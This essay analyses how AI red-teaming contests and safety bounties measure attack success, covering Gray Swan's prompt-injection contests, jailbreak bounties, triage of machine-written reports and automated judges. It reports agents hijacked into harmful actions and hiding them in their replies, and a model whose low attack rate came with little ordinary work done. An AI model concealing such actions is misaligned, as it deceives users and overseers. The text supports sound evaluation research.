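The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports such figures from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. With *p* at 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The real figures are lower, presumably because some targets failed quickly while others withstood all 100 attempts. The single-attempt rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker.

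Attack success rates also depend on what counts as a break. The second contest counted an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply concealed this. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed only about 24% of its harmful actions, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's published rate was 17 times Claude's, but the ratio would have been about eight if the contest had ignored concealment.

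A model can also get a low attack success rate by doing little. Reflection AI makes this point about Nemotron 3 Ultra. Fewer than 5% of attacks on the model succeeded in two of the company's own tests, but in one of those tests it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks even without any attack.

### Who makes the attempts

Two groups of attackers can produce very different rates on the same model. Suppose novices succeed in 0.5% of their attempts and experts in 5%. If experts make 10% of the attempts, the overall rate is

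0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

If experts make half the attempts, it is 2.75%. The model is the same, but its rate has nearly tripled.

The mix of novices and experts can even reverse a ranking. A second model might be harder for both groups to attack, with success rates of 0.4% for novices and 4% for experts. If experts make half the attempts on it, its overall rate is 2.2%, more than twice the first model's rate when experts make 10% of the attempts. The second model would look weaker, although anyone choosing between the two should prefer it.

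The 50 most active participants in the second contest, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of the chats, and the top-50 shares of submissions and breaks were about the same. If the same 50 people led on all three measures, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and stood out mainly for their persistence. That would make the contest less extreme than the invented example, though the 50 could still differ widely from one another.

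There is some evidence of such differences. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups of near-identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. Four each came from a single person. The largest group contained 63 attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that one contributor had skipped the contest, or spent the time on three models instead of nine, several rates might have been different. The number of breaks rose sharply for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 around the time people discovered attacks they could reuse widely.

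The timing of a model's entry also affects its attack success rate. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 to the first contest near the end, and contributors opened only 13,958 chats with it, compared with 80,895 for its predecessor o1. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that the late entry may have inflated o3's rate. By then, contributors had had weeks to learn what worked. o3's rate was 2.50%, slightly below o1's 2.56%, so a fairer comparison would probably have shown a larger improvement. In the second contest, GPT-5.1 joined at the start of the last wave, so its rate covers only that wave's scenarios.

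Testing models on different scenarios can distort the comparison even when a model takes part from the start. Three models in the second contest couldn't process images, so they skipped the computer-use scenarios. These were by far Gemini 2.5 Pro's weakest area, with 16.2% of attacks succeeding. Without them, Gemini would still have had the highest attack success rate, but by a much smaller margin.

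Concentration of effort also makes the rates less precise than they look. Dziemian and colleagues give the rate for agents with tools as 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval this narrow appears to treat every attempt as independent, but one person's attempts tend to have similar results. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are. Over the whole contest, *m* averages 585. Even if *ρ* were only 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, a confidence interval for the overall rate would be 2.6 times as wide as one that assumes independence. This would hardly affect a comparison between rates of 0.5% and 8.5%, but it might matter for two neighbours in the ranking, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%.

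### Attempts to make the comparison fair

Gray Swan hid the models' names in both contests. In the first, each model had one code name, such as Polaris or Capella. Everyone saw the same names, so word could spread that Capella was easy to attack. In the second, each participant saw a different random set of names, listed alphabetically. The platform preselected the first model on the list, so the default was effectively random, and people who never changed it didn't all attack the same model.

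These measures prevent contributors from choosing a model by reputation, but contributors can still notice after a few tries that one model is easier to attack than another. Participants could switch models freely, and they made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5.

Gray Swan also removed duplicates so that nobody could change a model's rate by sending the same attack repeatedly. Its software compared digital fingerprints of the attacks within each pairing of model and scenario. Changing one character gives an attack a completely different fingerprint, so near-copies remained. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that some people contributed many attempts using a single strategy. They left these attempts in because the right way to remove them was unclear. Removing exact repeats also has a small drawback, because the repeats might have shown how reliably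 an attack works.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that the ranking reflects the models themselves. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers didn't have systematically higher attack success rates. The ranking also stayed largely the same throughout the contest, and each model's number of breaks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts on it. If the ranking had depended on a few lucky discoveries, it would probably have shifted more during the contest.

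This is reasonable evidence that the large differences are real, but it doesn't rule out that the mix of attackers differed between models. A group of 160 people is only about a third of the participants, so two models could have had largely different attackers, and a count of people doesn't measure their skill or effort. The number of breaks would also grow steadily if the mix differed between models but stayed the same over time. Beginners might give up on a hard model sooner than experts do. Experts would then make a larger share of the attempts on that model, and the contest would understate its advantage over easier models.

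CAISI concludes that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments, because effort was uneven. The two positions are compatible if users look only for large gaps between models. The contest results do not support multiplying 0.5% by the number of emails an agent reads each day to estimate how often it will be hijacked.

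### Replaying the same attacks on every model

A more direct way to remove the influence of the attackers is to run the same set of successful attacks against every model. After the second contest, Gray Swan replayed its benchmark of 2,679 attacks on all 13 models and two others. Models that couldn't process images received 2,449 of them. The benchmark includes at most nine attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, which also reduces the influence of a prolific contributor.

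The replay rates were much higher than the contest rates, as expected, since every replayed attack had already worked at least once. Again, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, at 2.5%, and the other Claude models, Grok 4 and the GPT models did better than most of the rest. The replay results are probably the best support for the contest's ranking, because nobody could choose which model to attack in the replay.

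The bottom of the ranking changed, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but in the replay its rate was 45%, below Qwen3 VL at 53% and Nova 1 Premier at 51%. Gemini's contest rate may therefore partly reflect how much effort people put into attacking it, although the replay has its own biases and doesn't settle the question.

Rerunning each attack only once is one source of bias. Language models can respond differently to the same text, and many attacks failed when Gray Swan retried them on the model they had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. An attack that works one time in ten can enter the collection through one lucky success, then look useless because it will usually fail a single replay. Dziemian and colleagues say repeated runs would be better, but the size of the contest made them impractical.

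The replay was also biased because it included each contest model's own attacks, which were in the set because they had broken that model. Claude Opus 4.5 contributed 44 attacks. Its 2.5% attack success rate in the replay amounts to about 67 failures, and at least 22 of those must have come from its own 44. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the contest, so none of the attacks had been chosen for breaking it. Its rate was 16%, compared with 45% for its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had contributed 344 attacks. The bias is too small to explain that improvement, because even if all 344 had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have failed against about 37% of the others.

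The benchmark's most serious bias is that it takes more of its attacks from weaker models, because they are broken more often. Seven models from outside the Claude, GPT and Grok families account for 70% of the benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.5 for less than 2%. The source of the attacks affects the results because attacks that break a robust model usually work on weaker ones, while the reverse is rare. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore be 1% on a test made up of the Qwen3 VL attacks and at least 44% on one made up of the Claude Opus 4.5 attacks.

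The benchmark's mixture gives a result in between, which makes the robust models look better. An organiser could give equal weight to attacks from each source model, or publish separate results for each source, as Dziemian and colleagues did alongside the overall rates. The first contest's benchmark selected attacks more evenly, taking up to five for each pairing of model and behaviour. Its total of 4,700 is close to the maximum of 4,840 for 22 models and 44 behaviours, so robust models must have supplied nearly as many attacks as weak ones. A single attempt from this set broke the 19 models tested on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and ten attempts broke most models on nearly all of them.

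The main advantage of a contest over even a perfectly balanced set of attacks is that people adapt. CAISI values competitions because real attackers keep changing their methods, while the latest models are increasingly robust to known attacks. A fixed set is therefore good for comparing models at one moment, but it gradually becomes a poorer guide to what a new attacker could do.

### Later rounds

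The model scores from both contests are now out of date. Reflection AI lists further rounds of the indirect prompt injection contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The company also entered Beam in Gray Swan's three-week public contest in the autumn, and describes that contest as the largest and most realistic yet of its kind.

Developers tend to quote results from a newer fixed benchmark built with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, it uses 1,130 widely effective attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced the first contest's benchmark, on which the Claude models had scored almost perfectly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July results. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the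 time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls that model the company's most robust so far on the benchmark.

The gaps are large enough that the number of attempts has little effect on which model ranks first. A single attempt against GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the earlier contest, so they don't show that the newer model is two and a half times as safe. The earlier figure averages over everything contributors tried, while the later one covers only attacks selected because they work widely. The attacks on Claude Opus 5 also came from a fixed collection, whereas people in the earlier contest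 could study the model's replies and try again.

### What the instructions ask for

The organiser's instructions can change the attack success rate even when the attackers and models stay the same. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined the instructions for 228 exercises, 38 carried out by people and 190 by automated attackers. Some organisers told testers only to make the model behave badly. Others wrote hundreds of words, defining each harm, giving examples and listing forbidden actions.

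To measure the effect of such differences, they ran a simulation with AI models as the attackers. They took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the Korean university KAIST. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (to people's autonomy, their bodies or their minds) and three levels of detail. The least detailed versions named only the area, such as physical harm, while the most detailed named a specific harm within it.

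This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The researchers discarded failed responses, and another AI model scored the remaining 20,812 results from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more counted as a success.

The largest differences were these:

- **Examples.** Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't.
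- **Definitions of harm.** Instructions that defined the harm led to a lower rate, 15.1% compared with 18.7%.
- **Length.** Short and long instructions did better, at 18.0% and 19.2%, than those of medium length, at 14.9%.

More detail about the harm had a smaller effect overall, with success rates of 18.3%, 16.1% and 17.3% from the least detailed level to the most. The differences were larger for some types of harm. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest target, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the researchers asked for physical harm in general, but about 5% of the time when they named a particular kind, probably because the more explicit requests triggered the model's refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best.

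Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change of target model multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 1.31, and a typical change in the area of harm by about 1.24. An organiser's decision about which harms to look for can therefore matter nearly as much as the choice of model. They conclude that an attack success rate published without its instructions is "uninterpretable". This seems too strong for most of the effects they found, which are a few percentage points, but for GLM-5.2 the instructions changed the rate almost threefold.

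The researchers deliberately varied the area of harm and the level of detail, so they can attribute changes in the rate to these. The findings about examples and definitions are less firm, because the researchers inherited these from the five original texts. Comparing instructions with and without examples therefore means comparing a few organisations' texts, which also differ in other ways. The statistical tests allow for differences between the original texts, but they may still overstate the certainty, because they treat more than 20,000 attacks as separate observations when these came from only 45 sets of instructions. The main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model as the attacker and again as the target.

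People might respond differently. A language model follows the wording of its instructions closely, whereas a contestant competing for a prize may skim them, ask other participants what they mean, or ignore an example and reuse a method that worked last time. The simulation also left out money, and payment rules might matter more than wording in a real contest. An organiser could test the effect of wording by randomly assigning contributors to two versions of the instructions, with the same models and prizes.

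## Judging reports when invalid submissions are cheap

Before a submission can count as a break or earn a reward, somebody has to decide whether it shows a real failure. Bounty programs call this triage, which means sorting reports into valid, duplicate and invalid. Triage takes skilled people's time, and a language model can now write a convincing report faster than a person can check it.

### When a report is worth sending

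Let *p* be the chance that a report earns a reward, *R* the reward, and *c* the contributor's cost of producing the report. A contributor who wants only money should submit when

*pR* > *c*

With a $500 reward and a 1% chance of payment, a report earns its contributor $5 on average. That is too little for an hour's work, but enough if a language model writes the report for a few cents. A contributor who sends 100 such reports can expect $500. If checking each report takes half an hour of staff time at $100 an hour, the organiser spends $5,000 to find, on average, one valid report.

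The organiser can change this by asking for a deposit *d* and keeping it if the report fails. Submitting then pays only when

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*d* > *c*

The table gives the average gain from a report with a $500 reward, before the cost of writing it:

| Chance of payment | No deposit | $10 deposit | $50 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.00 | −$4.90 | −$44.50 |
| 5% | $25.00 | $15.50 | −$22.50 |
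| 50% | $250.00 | $245.00 | $225.00 |

A $10 deposit turns the 1% reporter's expected gain into a loss and costs the 50% reporter only $5 on average. Deterring the 5% reporter would take a deposit above about $26. If writing a report takes almost no effort, a deposit *d* deters everyone whose chance of payment is below *d*/(*R* + *d*), which is about 2% for a $10 deposit.

Deposits can also persuade contributors to check their findings. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, modelled a contributor who spends time *t* searching for flaws and time *v* checking what turned up. The search produces *D*(*t*) candidates, of which a share Φ are real. If the organiser pays *b* for each valid report and the contributor values an hour at *W*, the contributor gains

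*b*Φ*D*(*t*) − *W*(*t* + *v*)

Checking only lowers a contributor's payoff in this formula, because people who report every candidate unchecked still get paid for all the real ones. Laszka and colleagues proved that contributors in this model therefore do best not to check at all, however large the bounty. A larger bounty makes them search more, which also produces more invalid reports. The proof assumes that an invalid report does its sender no harm and that the organiser pays as much for an unchecked report as for a checked one.

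They then compared three rules that remove the first assumption. An organiser can accept reports only from people whose share of valid reports is high enough, limit how many reports each person sends, or deduct money for each invalid report, which works much like a lost deposit. Suppose a contributor can check four candidates an hour, 80% of candidates are false, and an hour of the contributor's time is worth $50. An hour of checking prevents 3.2 invalid reports, so it is worth doing if the deduction for each one is more than $15.63.

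Laszka and colleagues first simulated one type of contributor. The accuracy requirement and the deduction each improved the organiser's result by about 70%, and the limit improved it by 55%. They then added a second type who was worse at checking, and the improvements fell to 52% for the deduction, 31% for the accuracy requirement and 13% for the limit. The deduction did best because it let each contributor check as much as was worthwhile for them. The parameters were invented, so the sizes of these effects mean little. The limit was also easy to set badly, which left the organiser worse off than having no rule. When bounties were low, none of the rules helped.

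The bounty platform HackerOne said that invalid reports fell from 54% to about 25% of submissions after it introduced accuracy requirements and limits. This fits the model, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Strict rules may also keep out people with valid reports.

### Costs for honest contributors

Platforms have adopted more such rules as machine-written reports have multiplied. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists many of them. Cantina takes a deposit on each submission, which it keeps if the report is spam or low-effort AI output and returns if the contributor made an honest mistake. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn their first payment. The software project Node.js went furthest by blocking newcomers without a track record.

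Cantina's refund protects honest contributors, but somebody has to judge whether a report was made in good faith as well as whether it is valid. Deposits also give whoever keeps the forfeited money a reason to reject reports. An organiser could avoid this by giving forfeited deposits to charity.

Oyama and colleagues point out that attackers never submit reports, so these rules burden only the people who help the organiser. In their model, experts and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. When participation becomes more costly, some experts leave and attackers win more often. In the main example, the number of experts falls from about 26 to 9. The software company's costs rise by 9% if reports cost nothing to process, and fall only if processing is expensive enough.

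The model leaves out worthless reports, which are the main reason for the rules, so it can't establish whether a real platform should adopt the rules. It is more useful as a warning that a platform's figures for the average contributor can improve while the group as a whole finds less. In the model, the remaining experts face fewer rivals, so each one's chance of being first to find a flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

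Rules that depend on a contributor's track record can also turn early luck into a lasting advantage. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) examined 9,942 published reports from 316 bounty programs and found that nearly identical reports could receive different outcomes. Reporters with higher reputations did slightly better. The evidence is preliminary, but if reviewers favour established reporters and only people with good records may submit, a few early decisions could determine who gets to take part.

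Duplicates are a separate problem because they can be accurate. Programs often pay only the first person to report a flaw, and *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) argues that this race leads to hasty reports without essential details. AI tools probably increase duplication, since people who run the same model on the same target tend to find the same things. If ten people report the same real flaw and the organiser pays one of them, each has a 10% chance of payment despite being right. An organiser that takes deposits should therefore return them for duplicates. Duplicates are also informative in a safety evaluation, because a jailbreak that ten people find independently is probably easy for an attacker to find too.

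### How curl stopped paying

The open-source project curl is a well-documented example of a bounty strained by reports that take little effort to produce. Curl makes software for transferring data over the internet, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has about 30 billion installations. The case is only an analogue for AI safety, since people agree more readily on what counts as a security hole than on what counts as unsafe model behaviour.

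The curl project began its bug bounty in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. A low-severity flaw earned roughly $500 and a high-severity one almost $5,000, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. For years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people submitted many reports that AI tools had made up.

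Invalid reports that look credible take more work to reject. In December 2023, a HackerOne user with a decent reputation reported a memory error in curl, in proper English and with a suggested fix. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, read the code three times without finding the error. He then asked repeated questions and received more invented details before closing the report that afternoon.

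People had suggested charging reporters a small fee. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Instead, curl stopped paying reporters at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. The number of reports fell, but Stenberg warned in his weekly email of 12 February 2026 that the change of platform might be the reason. Some AI-written junk had already reached the new inbox.

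On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that GitHub's system lacked features the project needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports. From about that time, the reports became much better. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities returned to 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of a post by Stenberg. By late May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. In a November post published alongside *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

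It is unclear whether removing the money removed the bad reports, because AI tools for finding flaws improved at the same time, and reporters on other projects were using them too. In an informal poll that daily.dev describes, people from dozens of projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same change. Figures from HackerOne suggest that money alone hadn't caused the earlier flood of reports. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties but saw no meaningful rise in reports during the year in which curl's rose sharply.

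A better test would compare curl with similar projects that kept paying throughout 2026. Ending payment may still have deterred some people hoping for easy money, but curl's figures can't separate that effect from the effect of better tools. They do show that people will report flaws without being paid. In the formula above, *R* therefore has to include things like public credit for a discovery, and it may exceed *c* even when the cash reward is zero.

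Curl's experience does not show that payment is useless. Google's program received more high-value reports after it raised its rewards for the most serious flaws by up to 200% in July 2024, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). An unpaid program may miss some of these reports, though curl still receives serious ones. In October 2026, it brought forward a release to fix a reported high-severity flaw, its first of that severity since 2023, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

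Accurate reports have created a different problem, because many describe minor bugs and somebody still has to decide how much each one matters. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed the other four. By then they were badly overstretched. They had refused all vulnerability reports in July, and since 26 October they have asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that others can help.

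The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that HackerOne runs, had paid curl's rewards for years. HackerOne (2026) paused new submissions from 27 March, saying that AI-assisted research had changed the balance between finding flaws in open-source software and fixing them. It did not cite invalid reports as the reason. The fund paid only after a project had confirmed, fixed and published a flaw, so a false report could waste a maintainer's time but couldn't earn its sender anything. The finder received 80% of each reward and the project 20%, a split HackerOne is reconsidering. The pause also ended payments at Node.js, which had relied on the fund, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

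### Judging a model against its documentation

The 2024 exercise at DEF CON applied bounty methods to a language model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes it from the judges' perspective. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a filter for harmful requests and answers. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

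Behaviour counted as a flaw if it contradicted the model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers deliberately filled the card with claims the model couldn't meet. A panel, staffed mainly by the Allen Institute and its safety partner, judged whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence, and violated the documentation.

According to the prizewinner's account for CSET, the card said the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, so a single toxic answer was weak evidence against that claim. If the true figure is exactly 95%, a contributor who asks 20 such questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one toxic answer, but only a 1.6% chance of getting four or more. Four toxic answers would therefore be good evidence against the claim, as long as the contributor hadn't searched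 for an unlucky sample. Someone who ran the same test on 60 groups of people would have a 62% chance of finding at least one group with four or more toxic answers by luck.

The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so contributors couldn't show the panel only the failures. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. To save time, the judges made quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually for showing a single instance of a known kind of failure. The judges and a group of volunteers then explained the problems to contributors, which made teaching a large part of the work.

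During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and reserved $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Contributors responded by mass-producing jailbreaks, and the panel stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. A deposit that contributors lose if their submission is rejected wouldn't have solved this problem. If a jailbreak has a 90% chance of earning $50, a $10 deposit reduces its expected value only from $45 to $44. The jailbreaks did make the model misbehave, but each added little information, so the organisers had to demand more evidence.

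The small payments did have a benefit. One security engineer began with single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The engineer later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus, and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would not have persisted without the early $50 payments.

The winner of the top prize for a single report changed approach after realising that the real target was the model card. An early attempt to make OLMo agree with common legal misconceptions worked well, but somebody had to read every answer closely to confirm the error. Answers about laws that didn't exist were much easier to check, since any summary of such a law had to be false. Designing a test this way also saves the judges work.

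After that report, the developer amended the model card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice. This helps users who read the card, but it doesn't stop the model from giving legal advice. When a flaw is a conflict between a model and its documentation, a developer can resolve it by changing the documentation.

While reading the reports, the panel also found that WildGuard was more permissive than expected. When the filter detected a problem, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of replacing the answer with a guaranteed refusal. Many reports therefore partly reflected this set-up, which contributors couldn't see.

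McGregor and colleagues recommend a report template, public examples of successful reports, a reputation system, and a tool that lets contributors label each answer as safe or unsafe. They also think developers should limit what they claim a model is for. For example, a developer that lacks the experts to judge reports about medical advice should consider prohibiting that use.

### Automated judges

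Large contests need automated judges. A panel can handle 200 reports, but contributors to Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection submitted more than 67,000 attacks. At five minutes each, one person would need nearly three years of full-time work to judge them.

If the target is an agent, a program can check the record of its actions, for example to see whether it sent money to the attacker's account. This is usually more reliable than an opinion about a text, but the program checks only what its author thought of. If it accepts any transfer to that account, a transfer of zero dollars might count as a break. It also can't easily detect whether the agent's reply hid the transfer from the user, so Gray Swan's contest had a second judge score the reply. Raising the passing score would reject more false breaks but also more real ones.

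Contributors who get a quick verdict and can try again will learn what the judge accepts. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks. Somebody who submits 100 failed attacks then has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. They may believe that the attack worked, and will reuse its wording. A model might, for example, produce a weapon recipe that sounds alarming but is nonsense. If an AI judge reacts mainly to tone, contributors will get better at eliciting alarming nonsense, and the attack success rate will rise even though the model has produced nothing dangerous.

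False breaks distort the results of robust models most. If attacks succeeded 10% of the time on one model and 0.5% on another, and the judge wrongly accepted a further 0.5% of attempts on each, the published rates would be 10.5% and 1%. The second model would appear about ten times as robust as the first, when it is actually 20 times as robust.

An organiser can have an AI model judge submissions immediately and let contributors appeal to a person. Appeals correct only wrong rejections, because contributors don't appeal when their invalid submissions are accepted. Suppose 1,000 submissions include 100 real breaks, and the model accepts 90% of the real ones and 5% of the others. It accepts 90 real breaks and 45 false ones. If contributors successfully appeal all ten wrong rejections, 45 of the 145 accepted submissions, or 31%, are still false.

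The organiser can then put the accepted breaks through a stricter judge before publishing a success rate or building a benchmark. If that judge keeps 95% of the real breaks and 10% of the false ones, 95 real breaks and four or five false ones remain. Contributors can keep the prizes they have already won, and they can't adapt their attacks to the stricter judge if its verdicts stay private.

This works only if the judges make different mistakes. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used groups of AI agents to look for software flaws and try to refute each other's findings. The agents rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Yet ten dedicated reviewers unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and a single practical test showed that it did not exist. Agents also unanimously rejected a finding that later proved to be a real vulnerability.

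Agarwal cites research in which language models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, so a second AI judge may repeat the first one's error. A judge from a different model family may help. In Agarwal's project, such judges caught about five false findings that had passed the earlier stages. The DEF CON organisers, however, found automatic scoring without human labels more confusing than useful.

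For an AI contest, the nearest equivalent to Agarwal's practical test is to rerun the attack in a fresh session. That is easy if the attack makes an AI agent move money in a simulated bank. But if the attack produces a recipe for a nerve agent, nobody can safely test the recipe, so the organiser still needs an expert to judge whether it would work.

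## What a claimed or unclaimed safety bounty shows

A paid bounty shows that a model had a flaw. An unclaimed bounty suggests that the safeguards held, but the strength of that evidence depends on who was allowed to look for flaws, what counted as success, and whether anyone who found one had good reason to report it.

### What developers offer

In August 2024, Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make the protected model answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one method that worked on all ten. The full $15,000 would have come to about $5 for each hour the group spent, so many participants must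 have had reasons other than money.

Anthropic then let the public attack a demo version for a week in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. The challenge had eight levels, each with a forbidden question. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first person to pass all eight with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to pass them with several different jailbreaks. Four teams passed all eight. One used a universal jailbreak, one a "borderline-universal" one, and two used several. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, more than the $30,000 it had advertised.

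Anthropic's later bounties were private again. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced one in May 2025, offering up to $25,000 for breaking an updated version of the classifiers. By 2026 the maximum had risen to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

OpenAI's biology bounties also combine vetted contributors, a fixed set of questions and one large prize. In the GPT-5 round of August 2025, OpenAI offered a second prize of $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five, dropped the second prize and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding agent. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a standing private programme and doubled the reward to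 $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. The announcement gives no results from the earlier rounds, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI raised the reward because someone had won the previous one, because nobody came close, or because too few people applied.

OpenAI's public safety bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, had a maximum payment of $7,500 at its launch in March 2026, compared with $100,000 for security flaws, according to Quinn. The Effective Altruism Forum post counts only six rewarded safety reports since July 2025, with an average payment of $250, the programme's minimum, over the latest three months.

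Most other developers pay nothing for jailbreaks. In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google pays for other AI flaws, such as an assistant leaking a user's emails to an attacker, but not for getting a model to produce forbidden content. The main terms compare as follows:

| Programme | What earns the top reward | Top reward | Entry |
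|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | One jailbreak for all eight levels | $20,000 | Public |
| Anthropic, private programme in 2026 | A new jailbreak for a set of biology questions | $35,000 | Vetted, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | One prompt for ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | Vetted, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | One prompt for five biology questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | Vetted, with a non-disclosure agreement |
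| OpenAI, standing programme | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 or a later model | $50,000 | Vetted, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Harm through an agent and similar flaws, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 at launch | Public |
| Google | Harmful actions or data leaks by AI products, but not jailbreaks | $20,000 | Public |

### What the conditions leave out

OpenAI sensibly requires one prompt that gets the model to answer every question, because somebody trying to make a biological weapon would need help with many steps. A method that works on every question is therefore more dangerous than one lucky answer. But a contributor who can reliably get one very dangerous answer can't claim the main prize, and neither can one who needs a different prompt for each question, even though a patient attacker could do the same. Two of the four teams that Anthropic paid in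 February 2025 had used several jailbreaks, and OpenAI wouldn't have owed them anything under its GPT-5.5 terms.

A bounty is also harder to win when it has more questions. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it will work on all ten questions about 11% of the time and on all five about 33% of the time. The GPT-5.5 challenge may therefore have been easier to win than the GPT-5 one even if the safeguards were equally strong. If one bounty was claimed and the other wasn't, that wouldn't show which model was safer.

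In both rounds, OpenAI promised the prize only to the first finder. A second contributor with a different jailbreak was not guaranteed payment for reporting it, so OpenAI might fix the first without learning of the second. The rule may also discourage people who expect strong competition from trying. The July announcement doesn't mention this restriction.

Vetting keeps out most time-wasters and reduces the risk of helping someone dangerous, but it also excludes people who find a flaw by accident or lack the usual credentials. The top performer on Gray Swan's original Arena, a lawyer, might have struggled to get into a programme for people with experience in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity.

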